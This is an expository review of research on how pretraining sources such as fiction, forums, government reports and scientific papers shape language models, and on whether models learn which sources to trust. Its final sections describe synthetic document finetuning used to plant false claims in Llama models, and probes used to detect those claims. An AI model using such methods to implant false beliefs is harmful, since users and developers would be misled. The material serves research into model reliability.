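Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, avoided retraining by making an already trained model, Llama-2-7B, forget one source at a time. They trained it to give the source's text a lower probability. Whenever its predictions on other text got worse, they paused and trained it on other text until they recovered. They stopped once the model predicted the source's text as badly as the original model predicted the same text cut into short pieces and shuffled.

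Of the 48 datasets that Zhao and colleagues made a model forget, books affected the widest range of abilities. Forgetting them reduced 16 abilities by more than the average amount, compared with 14 for GitHub. The method probably exaggerates such effects, because a model that had never trained on a novel would still predict a novel's text much better than shuffled fragments. In Roland and So's experiment, for example, the BERT trained only on Wikipedia correctly guessed 54% of the hidden words in novels. Forgetting can also spread to related subjects. After Zhao and colleagues' model forgot Wikipedia's mathematics articles, its perplexity on physics articles rose from 5.5 to 10.6.

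*Stacked from One* (2026), which proposes a way for models to handle longer text, reports worse perplexity when further training leaves out Books3. It suggests that Books3 helps because expert writers produced well-structured text with little noise. Since the tests include passages of up to 128,000 tokens, training on long documents is at least as plausible an explanation.

### Fiction and nonfiction books in Norwegian

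None of these experiments separates fiction from other books. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) tests the two separately. This was possible because Norway's Ministry of Culture and Equality needed evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, and the National Library had catalogue data and digital copies of almost every book in Norwegian.

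They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 40 billion words of web pages, code, government reports and other text, without protected books or newspapers. They then made copies of this base model and trained each for about 40 billion more tokens on a different collection. The table shows six of the nine skills they tested and the total for all nine.

| Skill | Base model | Fiction added | Nonfiction added | Newspapers added |
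|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Total for nine skills | 414.0 | 408.2 | 427.4 | 440.4 |

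Fiction lowered the total by 1.4%, while nonfiction raised it by 3.2%. The paper describes fiction as the only addition that lowered the total, but its detailed scores show that translated books also lowered it, by 1.1%. Translated books have much the same pattern of scores as fiction, perhaps because many of them are novels.

The comparison between fiction and nonfiction is more reliable than the comparison of either with the base model. De la Rosa and colleagues didn't train a copy for the same extra time on more of the base data, so they can't separate the effect of the new text from that of further training on a narrow collection. The narrow training may be why reading comprehension fell in all three columns. Fiction and nonfiction books are also similar in length, averaging about 45,000 and 34,000 words. The fiction collection was smaller, so the model went through it three to four times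 and the nonfiction only about 1.5 times, but repetition on that scale usually does little harm.

Fiction's low total has little to do with world knowledge, which accounts for only 1.3 of the 19.2 points between the two totals. The Norwegian language tests, which cover commas, grammar and idioms, account for 11.3 points.

Another 8.5 points come from fairness and truthfulness, but this is weak evidence that fiction makes a model less truthful. Newspapers lowered that score just as much, although they report real events. The category also combines a truthfulness test with a test of social bias, so the score could fall without any increase in factual errors.

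### A comparison of 92 released models

Ablations use one or a few models, usually small ones. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) instead looked for patterns across 92 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models had between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. The researchers recorded each model's design and, where its developers had published them, the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in its training data. They then fitted decision trees to predict benchmark scores from this information.

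Many developers don't publish their mixtures, so the researchers also estimated them. They had each model generate at least 5,000 passages from only a start marker, then used a classifier to sort the passages by kind. For models with known mixtures, the share of web-like passages had a correlation of 0.92 with the real share of web text.

Adding this information to model size and the number of training tokens reduced the average prediction error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%. The largest improvement was on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of passages from novels. Models trained on more code did worse on it, and 15% to 25% code was the best compromise between performance on programming and on ordinary language.

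Models that generated more web-like text tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. This correlation may not be causal, because those models may also differ from the others in age, filtering or other ways the researchers didn't record.

To test this, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues trained models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of web and other text. Accuracy on TruthfulQA followed the expected pattern, but a second measure, based on the loss, was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. Even a clear result wouldn't have shown which kind of text should replace the web pages. The study's main findings also don't include separate effects for books or academic papers, so they can't show whether fiction makes models less truthful.

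### Forum text

Removing social text from The Pile raised the average score by 0.4, which is well within the likely noise. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of discussion text, but the category made up only 1.2% of the corpus, too little to include all of Stack Exchange.

The evidence for Stack Exchange is more favourable but less direct. Zhao and colleagues split its posts by number of "likes". Making a model forget the more popular posts considerably worsened its performance on reasoning and long texts, and Stack Exchange as a whole was important for advanced mathematics. Because Stack Exchange consists largely of technical questions with worked answers, these results may not apply to forums where people argue about politics or share personal experiences.

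Adding Reddit data produced no consistent gains in OLMoE, but Reddit content rewritten as multiple-choice questions improved results in Olmo 3. These experiments don't separate opinion from technical help, so they don't establish what opinion contributes.

### Government reports

None of the experiments in this section isolates the effect of government reports. The Norwegian base data included them, but every copy of the model had trained on the same ones. Zhao and colleagues did not remove any government collections, and the study of 92 models has no category for official documents.

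The closest evidence on government text comes from removing The Pile's legal text, which lowered the average score by 0.6. Court opinions are official documents, but they have little in common with labour surveys or water-quality reports, so it would be risky to apply the result to government text in general.

Ablations would also have to account for the large amount of government information that reaches a model through other sources. Newspapers report unemployment figures and Wikipedia cites census data, so a model trained without official reports could still learn many of their main findings.

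Quality filters may also remove good text before the experiment starts. De la Rosa and colleagues found that government documents differed so much from Wikipedia that judging their quality required a separate language model. A developer who scored them by resemblance to Wikipedia might discard many good reports.

### Scientific papers

The effect of scientific papers depends strongly on how closely the test matches them. When Longpre and colleagues removed biomedical papers, scores on biomedical questions fell by 5.8. Removing the other academic papers, mostly in advanced science and mathematics, had almost no effect on the average score and raised the score on academic questions by 2.2.

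Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover enough academic subjects to make up for the missing papers. They also note that their test questions rarely required more scientific depth than Wikipedia offers. A test of research-level mathematics might have given a very different result. The weights that Wettig and colleagues fitted with WebOrganizer also depended on the benchmark, with academic writing gaining weight for MMLU and losing it for HellaSwag.

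Making Llama-2-7B forget arXiv papers strongly affected its understanding of text but had less effect on its answers to questions about the world. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the papers' complexity and distance from common knowledge.

Papers may also be more useful at some stages of training than at others. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied 18 training runs of models in the Pythia family, all trained on The Pile. They measured the influence of a batch of text B_t by how far it moved the model's parameters towards their final values:

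$$\text{influence}(B_t) = \lVert \theta^* - \theta_t \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta^* - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here θ_t is the set of parameters before the batch, θ_{t+1} the set after it and θ* the set at the end of training. The influence is positive if the batch moves the parameters closer to θ*. The researchers estimated the influence of individual passages from 26 subject areas. Early in training, passages about science and computing were common among the least influential. Later, passages about books and literature increasingly replaced them, while scientific and technical text became more common among the most influential.

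This is consistent with training on general text first and specialised text later, but the evidence doesn't come from an ablation. A passage can move a model towards its final parameters without improving it on any test, and the literature category includes articles about novelists as well as novels. The estimates were also weakest early in training. On the smallest model, their correlation with the exact values was about 0.6 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, compared with 0.95 after 100,000 steps.

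### Why removing fiction could help on one test and hurt on another

Replacing novels with encyclopedia articles gives a model more statements about real people and places, but fewer examples of people talking, misunderstanding each other and changing their minds. A test of world knowledge would show only the benefit of this change, because it doesn't measure how well the model follows a conversation.

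The losses that Roland and So measured show how the test can decide the result. Suppose a developer's test text is a mixture of novels and Wikipedia, with novels making up a share s. Training with novels lowers the loss on the novels by 0.72 and raises it on Wikipedia by 0.16, so it lowers the average loss when

$$0.72\,s > 0.16\,(1 - s), \quad \text{or} \quad s > 0.18$$

A developer comparing the same two models would conclude that novels make a model worse if 10% of the test text were fiction, but better if 50% were.

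The Norwegian results show a milder version of this conflict. The copy trained on fiction scored 1.4 points lower than the base model on world knowledge and 1.5 points higher on common-sense reasoning. It also produced the most varied text of all the copies, though that doesn't mean it wrote good dialogue. None of the tests checked whether the model could follow a plot or explain why a character had lied, so De la Rosa and colleagues recommend new tests of creative writing and plot understanding.

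The evidence for the likely harm to dialogue therefore comes mostly from BERT's predictions of single words. To measure this harm in a current model, researchers would need to replace novels with nonfiction books of similar length, keep the number of tokens the same, and test both factual questions and long conversations between characters. They would also need several training runs with each set of books, because the differences in existing studies are often small enough to be due to chance.

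## Whether models learn which sources to trust

Researchers can measure what novels contribute as a group by removing them from a corpus, but this doesn't test whether a model gives a claim less weight because it came from a novel. Most pipelines discard the web address and byline, so a model that treats sources differently must have learned to recognise them from the text.

### Why a model might not need labels

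A model can't predict text well without learning that novels and encyclopedias follow different rules. A character in a novel may ride a dragon to work, while an encyclopedia article on commuting won't mention dragons. A model that recognises which kind of text it is processing will have a lower loss on both. If s stands for the kind of source, its prediction is in effect

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_s p(s \mid \text{context})\; p(\text{answer} \mid s, \text{context})$$

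Suppose a passage comes from either an encyclopedia or a joking forum thread, and encyclopedias name Canberra as Australia's capital 99% of the time while joking threads do so 50% of the time. If the passage's style makes it 99% likely to be from an encyclopedia, the model gives Canberra a probability of 98.5%. If the style makes an encyclopedia only 5% likely, the probability falls to 52%. The jokes do little damage as long as the model can tell which style it is continuing.

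A plain question, however, has little style. If the model assigns an 80% chance that the text is encyclopedic, it gives Canberra a probability of 89%, so the jokes still influence the answer. Later training as an assistant may push the model towards the more careful kind of source. This training would do less to counter a false claim in an encyclopedic style, which already looks as if it came from a careful source.

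Ahdritz and Kleiman doubt that models learn much about sources in this way. They argue that a model trained on unlabelled documents has to distinguish sources mainly by superficial style. It also rarely processes two documents on the same subject together, so it can detect a contradiction only by comparing a document with what it has already learned. It has no clear record of where that knowledge came from.

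Research on fake-news detection shows that classifiers can score well using style alone. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a widely used collection of real and fake news articles on which classifiers get very high scores. One metadata field reveals whether each article is real or fake, but deleting it and two other giveaways lowers the score by only 1.21 points. The classifier relies on the editorial conventions of particular outlets. It does worse on articles from other outlets and on other topics, but not on articles that differ only in date. The paper finds no evidence that the classifier uses the content that makes an article true or false.

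A language model can draw on far more knowledge than such a classifier, and could in principle check a claim against everything else it has learned. It is harder to say whether the model also learns less from a source whose earlier claims turned out to be wrong.

### An experiment with reliable and unreliable tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by inventing two sources and controlling how often each was right. They used a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and facts about 4,000 famous people. The experiment had four steps:

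1. The researchers replaced most of the people's names with random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". They wrote definitions that state who each alias is, and began every definition with one of two tags. The tags were random six-character strings, so they meant nothing to the model beforehand.
2. In the first stage of training, the model trained on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. For one tag, the answers always fitted the person in the definition. If the definition identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". For the other tag, the answers never fitted. A definition might identify abc as Socrates while the answers had abc living in Britain.
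3. In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions, with new people and new aliases. Some had the consistent tag and some had the inconsistent one, but there were no questions to confirm or contradict them.
4. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases.

Each definition and each question was a separate document, so the model never had a definition in its context when it answered. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with different aliases and tags, so the results are unlikely to depend on any one alias or tag.

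The model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the consistent tag. All the new definitions were correct, so making less use of those with the other tag reduced the model's accuracy. This would have been the right approach if that source had continued to be wrong. The researchers describe the differences as small but significant. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training in the first stage changed what the model learned from new text in the second.

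The loss on the new definitions was nearly the same for both tags. The difference appeared only when the model had to use the definitions to answer questions, so a developer who monitored only the training loss would have missed it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them alike, but the difference in treatment grew as the tags became more informative. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model absorbed false definitions with the first tag more than true definitions with the second. It had also trained on five questions about each alias that showed which definitions were wrong, so a source's record can outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim.

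Larger Pythia models showed a stronger effect, which first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. The researchers had expected this, because recognizing that a definition conflicts with the answers requires prior knowledge, such as the fact that Socrates didn't live in Britain. To remove that requirement, they trained a much smaller model from scratch on definitions that assigned numbers to aliases. The questions were about whether an alias's number was in a list. The effect was weak but statistically significant, so the threshold at 1 billion parameters probably has more to do with knowledge of famous people than with the learning process.

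One result fits poorly with the idea that the model had learned to trust the consistent tag. In the second stage, some definitions had a third tag that was new to the model. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the consistent one. They say they are unsure how to explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the consistent tag.

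This leaves open whether the first stage taught the model to trust one source or only to discount the other. On the direct question, both familiar tags did worse than an unknown source, and the inconsistent tag did worst. The experiment is stronger evidence that a model can learn to treat two sources differently than that it absorbs more from a source with a good record.

### What could produce the effect

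The researchers' main hypothesis concerns how the gradients of different documents relate to each other. If the model takes one small training step of size η on a definition d, the loss on a related question q changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_d \cdot \nabla L_q$$

where ∇L_d and ∇L_q are the gradients of the loss on the definition and on the question. If they point in similar directions, their product is positive, so training on the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition without getting any better at the question.

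Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angle between these gradients during the first stage, using definitions the model hadn't yet trained on. The gradients matched more closely when the definition had the consistent tag, which supports the hypothesis but doesn't explain how the match arises. The researchers suspected a known side effect of training on small batches of documents, and the difference between tags did shrink with larger batches. But the model's accuracy also fell on every kind of question, so the test was inconclusive.

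The model probably doesn't store both kinds of definition and then use only the reliable kind by looking up where it learned each one. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify which tag an alias's definition had carried, based on the model's internal activations as it answered a question about that alias. The classifier failed in the standard version of the experiment.

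*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers how reliable a source is because this would explain the rest of its training data. This describes the behaviour usefully, but given the classifier's failure, the model probably doesn't use a list of good and bad sources.

The conditions were also much more favourable than those in pre-training. Every definition began with a tag that never changed, and in the main experiment each source was either always right or always wrong. Real sources are right about some things and wrong about others, and a web page without its address may be identifiable only by its style. The effect also mostly disappeared when the person's name came before the alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say the next step is to reproduce the effect with the kind of data that real models train on.

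### TechNews and BusinessNews

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran a similar experiment with sources that look more like real ones. They wrote descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots, including the task each one performs. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of every chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a named source, each agreeing with one of the outlets. They defined an outlet's reliability as the proportion of these unattributed descriptions that agreed with it.

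The researchers trained the largest version of GPT-3 on this material, then asked it about the other 20 chatbots, for which the material contained only the two conflicting reports.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

With equally reliable outlets, the answers should split evenly, and the 60% in the last row could be chance. The other rows show that the model applied an outlet's record to new chatbots, even when that outlet had been wrong a quarter of the time. They don't show how strong the preference was. If the model answers with whichever description it assigns the higher probability, a slight lean towards TechNews is enough to produce a score near 100%.

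In this experiment, the model only had to recall a description. In their other experiments, Berglund and colleagues found that models had much more difficulty acting on a description, for example by replying in German after training on text that says a chatbot replies in German. They tried varying the reliability of the sources in this harder task, but the early results were inconclusive.

In both experiments, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training data. A model has no other standard during pre-training, because it can't check claims against the world. If most of a corpus repeats a conspiracy theory, a website that promotes the theory will count as reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of the same danger.

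### When repetition outweighs the source

The competing sources in the experiments with tags and outlets also made about the same number of statements, so those experiments did not test the effect of frequency. On the web, a false claim may appear thousands of times and its correction once. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that the frequency of a fact in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. This relationship appears early in pre-training and strengthens later.

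The more frequent answer is sometimes the one more likely to be right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a reference work is right 90% of the time and forum posts are right 60% of the time. The reference work gives one answer and ten posts give the other. If the posts are independent, they favour their answer by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, while the reference work favours its answer by 9 to 1, so the posts' answer is about 86% likely to be right. But if nine of the ten posts copied the first, they amount to a single post, and the reference work's answer is 86% likely to be right. The correct conclusion depends on whether the posts are independent, and a model can't determine this just by counting them.

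Deduplication removes many copies before training, but it usually misses paraphrases of the same claim. These paraphrases may influence a model more than exact copies do. When Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of a description of each chatbot, the model performed the described task at most 6% of the time, against 2% without training. When they used 300 paraphrases instead, it performed the task 17% of the time.

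In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether correct statements have any advantage over incorrect ones that appear equally often. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Nothing in the text identified who wrote each solution. The wrong solutions contained either random errors or errors from a single false rule applied to every problem of a given type.

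Researchers usually measure a model's preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer, and Krestnikov shows why this can mislead. If half the documents are correct and the rest divide evenly among ten different errors, a model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct answer is ten times as likely as any single error, although half the documents are wrong. A fairer measure is the correct answer's share of the total probability given to the correct answer and all possible errors.

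By that measure, the correct share for a model with 86 million parameters was 59.0% when the errors were random, compared with the 50% that frequency alone would give. Smaller models showed no such preference on this corpus. When the errors followed a single false rule, the correct share stayed close to 50% in models of every size, up to 3 billion parameters. The same thing happened with Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov consistently replaced names, so that every mention of France became Japan. The one exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem, where the correct share was 55.6%.

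The model usually preferred the false solution when the false rule was more common than the correct one. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors were less damaging, as the table shows for a model with 86 million parameters.

| Random errors per correct solution | Correct share expected from frequency | Actual correct share |
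|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The models always gave the correct answer more probability than its frequency would predict, but that probability still fell as errors became more common. These models are tiny and the problems artificial, so the exact figures won't carry over to commercial models. The distinction between scattered and consistent errors is more likely to carry over, because it follows partly from arithmetic. People who misremember a date give many different wrong dates, so each one is rare, while people who repeat a popular myth all give the same wrong answer, which can then rival the correct one in frequency.

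When training texts conflict, their style may affect which claims a model learns. Krestnikov cites *Formality is Favored* (2024) for the finding that models favour claims from text that is more formal and has better surface quality. This would usually give a scientific paper an advantage over a forum post, but it would also help a myth written in formal prose.

### Judging a source in the prompt

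The discussion so far has covered how training shapes a model's parameters. A trained model also processes text in its prompt, such as search results, without changing those parameters. It might identify a poor source there even if it learned many false claims in training. It might also copy from websites that it can correctly classify as unreliable.

Soon after their full release, Google's AI Overviews, which use its Gemini model to summarise search results, advised users to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. According to Ahdritz and Kleiman, the advice apparently came from joking Reddit posts and articles in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. These errors are evidence of how Gemini handled search results, but they don't show that it had learned the jokes as facts during pre-training.

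Ahdritz and Kleiman's SMeL Test measures this kind of failure with documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters. Every prompt instructs the model to judge its sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. In the first task, the model gets a single dubious document containing the answer to a question, along with 15 irrelevant web pages, and must say "I don't know" if it has no reliable information. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different answers. In the third, the model must write a factual summary based on one document of each kind. The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction and any reliable document was in the style of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

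| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the story | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Choose between story and encyclopedia | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Keep the story out of a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

Every model tested had an error rate above 35% on the first task, and most repeated the dubious information almost every time. Yet o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, nearly always chose the encyclopedia over the story when it had both. It must have been able to tell them apart, but it failed to leave a question unanswered when a story was the only source.

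When asked, all the models could also identify which sources were better. In one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro first noted that fan fiction is creative writing and should be used with caution, then drafted a sentence about possible grants, and finally named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story. On the real news articles, it sometimes described the Reuters report as more trustworthy but still answered "I don't know".

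Bigger models within the same family weren't reliably better. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 clearly beat the 4-billion one in only one category, documents without a named source. Reasoning helped more, probably because it let the model write down its judgement of a source and use it later. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test is somewhat artificial, since some models suspected that the agencies were invented.

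Other evidence also suggests that models encode more information about sources than they use. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) extracted a credibility ranking of eight news brands from a model that processes images and text. The ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. With only eight brands, the true figure is very uncertain, and the paper's interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00.

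The origin of such rankings is less clear. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how often each news source appears in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards" in several pre-training corpora. The counts didn't match the models' preferences. They are a crude measure of reputation, though, and some of the documents may use the phrase to criticize an outlet for lacking such standards.

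### Government, newspapers and repeated posts

The SMeL documents differ in both style and source, so a model could succeed by recognising the style. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) removed this clue by putting conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations into plain tables. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. They tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families on 7,440 pairs of tables, presenting each pair in both orders.

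For every pair, they recorded how much the model's answer moved when they added the sources:

$$\text{SP} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

P(A) is the probability the model assigns to the first of the two answers. If it rises from 50% to 60% when a government agency supports that answer and a social media user supports the other, the preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

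Overall, the models preferred government agencies as sources, then newspapers, ahead of individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both types of institution above both types of individual. All the models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender and academic title had only weak effects. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers let the models say that the question couldn't be answered.

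The ranking didn't survive repetition. When the same social media user's table appeared twice and the government agency's once, every model switched to the social media version. The researchers compared three arrangements to find out why:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
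| Two users, named together on one table | 6.2 points |

A second user adds evidence in a way that a second copy of the same table does not. A careful reader would therefore respond to the first and third arrangements in the same way and ignore the repetition in the second, but the models did almost the opposite. Most of them also preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table with a named source.

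Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained the smallest Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The training carried over to kinds of source it hadn't included, although all the test questions were about tables.

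Asking a model which source it finds more credible is an imperfect way to predict what it will do. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but significantly stronger. In another 38, it was in the opposite direction. For instance, the two models that had favoured younger people when choosing between tables said, when asked, that older people were more credible.

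All 13 models had been further trained as assistants, so the ranking can't be attributed to pre-training alone. The ranking also doesn't show that the models favour accurate sources, because the agencies and newspapers were fictional and had no record of being right or wrong. The models could respond only to the type of institution.

### Whether newer models do better

Choosing between two newspapers with different records for accuracy is a finer test than choosing between a newspaper and an anonymous account. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, gave this test to 13 models, including GPT-5. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a real news site had given a particular figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in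 reliability, as measured by a composite of existing ratings.

A careful model should change its answer more when a more reliable site supplies the same figure. The researchers counted how often this happened for pairs of sites that differed in reliability. A model that ignored reliability would score about 50%, and over nearly 670,000 trials the models scored close to that. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect.

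The models were also about as likely to move away from the truth as towards it after receiving a new figure. Newer and larger models did better at this but were no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones. Simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the source before answering, improved some aspects of its judgement.

This result is compatible with the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. A government agency and a social media account are different types of source, and you can tell them apart by name alone, whereas two news sites can have similar names and styles but very different records. A rating for a whole site is also a rough guide, and *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that a source's credibility can depend on the claim.

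A model can fail this test either because it doesn't know how reliable a site is or because it doesn't use what it knows. Researchers can rule out the first explanation by stating the reliability in the prompt. Suppose a source is right a fraction r of the time on questions with four options, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three. By Bayes' rule, its recommendation should multiply the odds of the recommended option, relative to any other option, by

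$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At 90% reliability, the factor is 27. At 25%, which is no better than guessing, the factor is 1, so the model should ignore the source. At 0%, the recommended option must be wrong.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave recent models wrong answers from sources it described as 20%, 50% or 90% reliable. Gemma's score on the paper's measure of susceptibility rose from 1.3% at the lowest reliability to 58.6% at the highest, and Claude's rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4's changed comparatively little, and Qwen3-32B followed low- and high-reliability sources at similar rates. A strong response to a 90% source isn't necessarily a fault, because such a source would normally deserve a lot of weight.

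Predictors described as inaccurate provide a clearer test. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told a Gemma and a Qwen model that a predictor had chosen a particular answer to an MMLU question, and varied only the predictor's stated accuracy. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's answer when the stated accuracy was 25%. They did so even when it was 0%, which was a reason to rule that answer out.

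## When a label of fiction or falsehood is ignored

Warnings in a prompt, such as a stated accuracy of 0%, didn't always stop models from following a source. A warning in a training document could matter more, because it might affect every later answer. A developer who wants the variety of fiction without its false claims might keep the stories and mark them as invented. In experiments, such marking has mostly worked poorly, but the training differed from pre-training, which limits how far the results apply.

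### Planting a false claim

To test whether a label works, researchers need a claim that the model doesn't already accept and control over the documents that state it. Synthetic document finetuning provides both by training a finished model further on generated documents that all assert the chosen claim.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method on Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model from Meta, usually planting one claim at a time:

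1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. In one such world, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.
2. A language model proposed kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote the documents and revised them.
3. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text of both.

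Each generated document began with a short tag that was excluded from the training loss. The tag and the web pages made the model less likely to mention the planted claim in answers about other topics. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model's original ones.

The 24 planted claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies. Others were technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The claims that Slocum and colleagues call egregious contradict basic knowledge. One is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

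### How researchers measure belief

"Belief" in this research describes behaviour. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) defines it as acting as if a claim were true, and uses many of the same tests as Slocum and colleagues.

A model that answers "450°F" to a direct question may only be repeating a sentence from training, so Slocum and colleagues also set tasks that depend on the temperature without asking for it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test whether the model would keep to the claim when challenged, they told it that its recent finetuning had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim over four turns.

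Their remaining evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. If h is the vector of activations at the end of a statement, the probe estimates the probability that the model represents the statement as true:

$$p_{\text{true}}(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researchers fitted the probe's parameters, v and b, to ordinary true and false statements, then applied the probe to the planted claim and the fact it replaced. They counted the planting as successful if the probe classified the planted claim as true and the fact as false.

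Most planted claims passed all these tests, but the egregious ones did less well. The model with the altered law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Llama also passed many of the tests when the researchers only put a claim in its prompt, but it often abandoned the claim in debate. The probe also classified those prompted claims as true, so a probe result is weak evidence of belief without behavioural tests.

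Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, including true statements planted in the same way. It detected most of the falsehoods in a smaller Llama model, but none about events after the model's training data ended. Sutradhar and Roger instead translated activations into words and measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. In a finetuned Qwen3-8B model, these words appeared when the model processed a false claim it hadn't trained on, but not when it processed the claim planted in it.

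### How a model learns invented facts

Synthetic document finetuning packs thousands of documents about one claim into a short run. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, used a more diluted mixture to study how models learn about events that never happened. They had GPT-4o invent 100 realistic events and outline the people, places and details of each. From each outline, GPT-4o wrote news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, and then questions about them. The researchers tested models only on questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the documents.

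They then continued training pre-trained Llama and Gemma models on batches with about 5% invented documents and 95% web text. Accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the questions rose, even though the models never trained on the questions, and it rose more in larger models. Accuracy did not rise when the models trained on the web text alone. With 50% or 100% invented text, the models memorised documents word for word and at no stage also got better at related text.

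The models learned least from the outlines, even though the outlines state the facts most plainly and the models soon memorised them. Several accounts of an event in different styles worked better. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that, with the total fixed at 40,000 documents, making the documents more varied changed little on direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect tasks. An invented world that appears in a novel, its sequels and thousands of pieces of fan fiction is therefore well suited to being learned.

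Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that accuracy rose, though somewhat less, on questions about events they had kept out of training, so part of the improvement wasn't knowledge of particular events. The models may have learned what sort of names and details GPT-4o tends to invent, which would help them guess. The questions also can't measure belief, since a reader can answer questions about a novel's plot without thinking it happened.

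### Documents that say they are false

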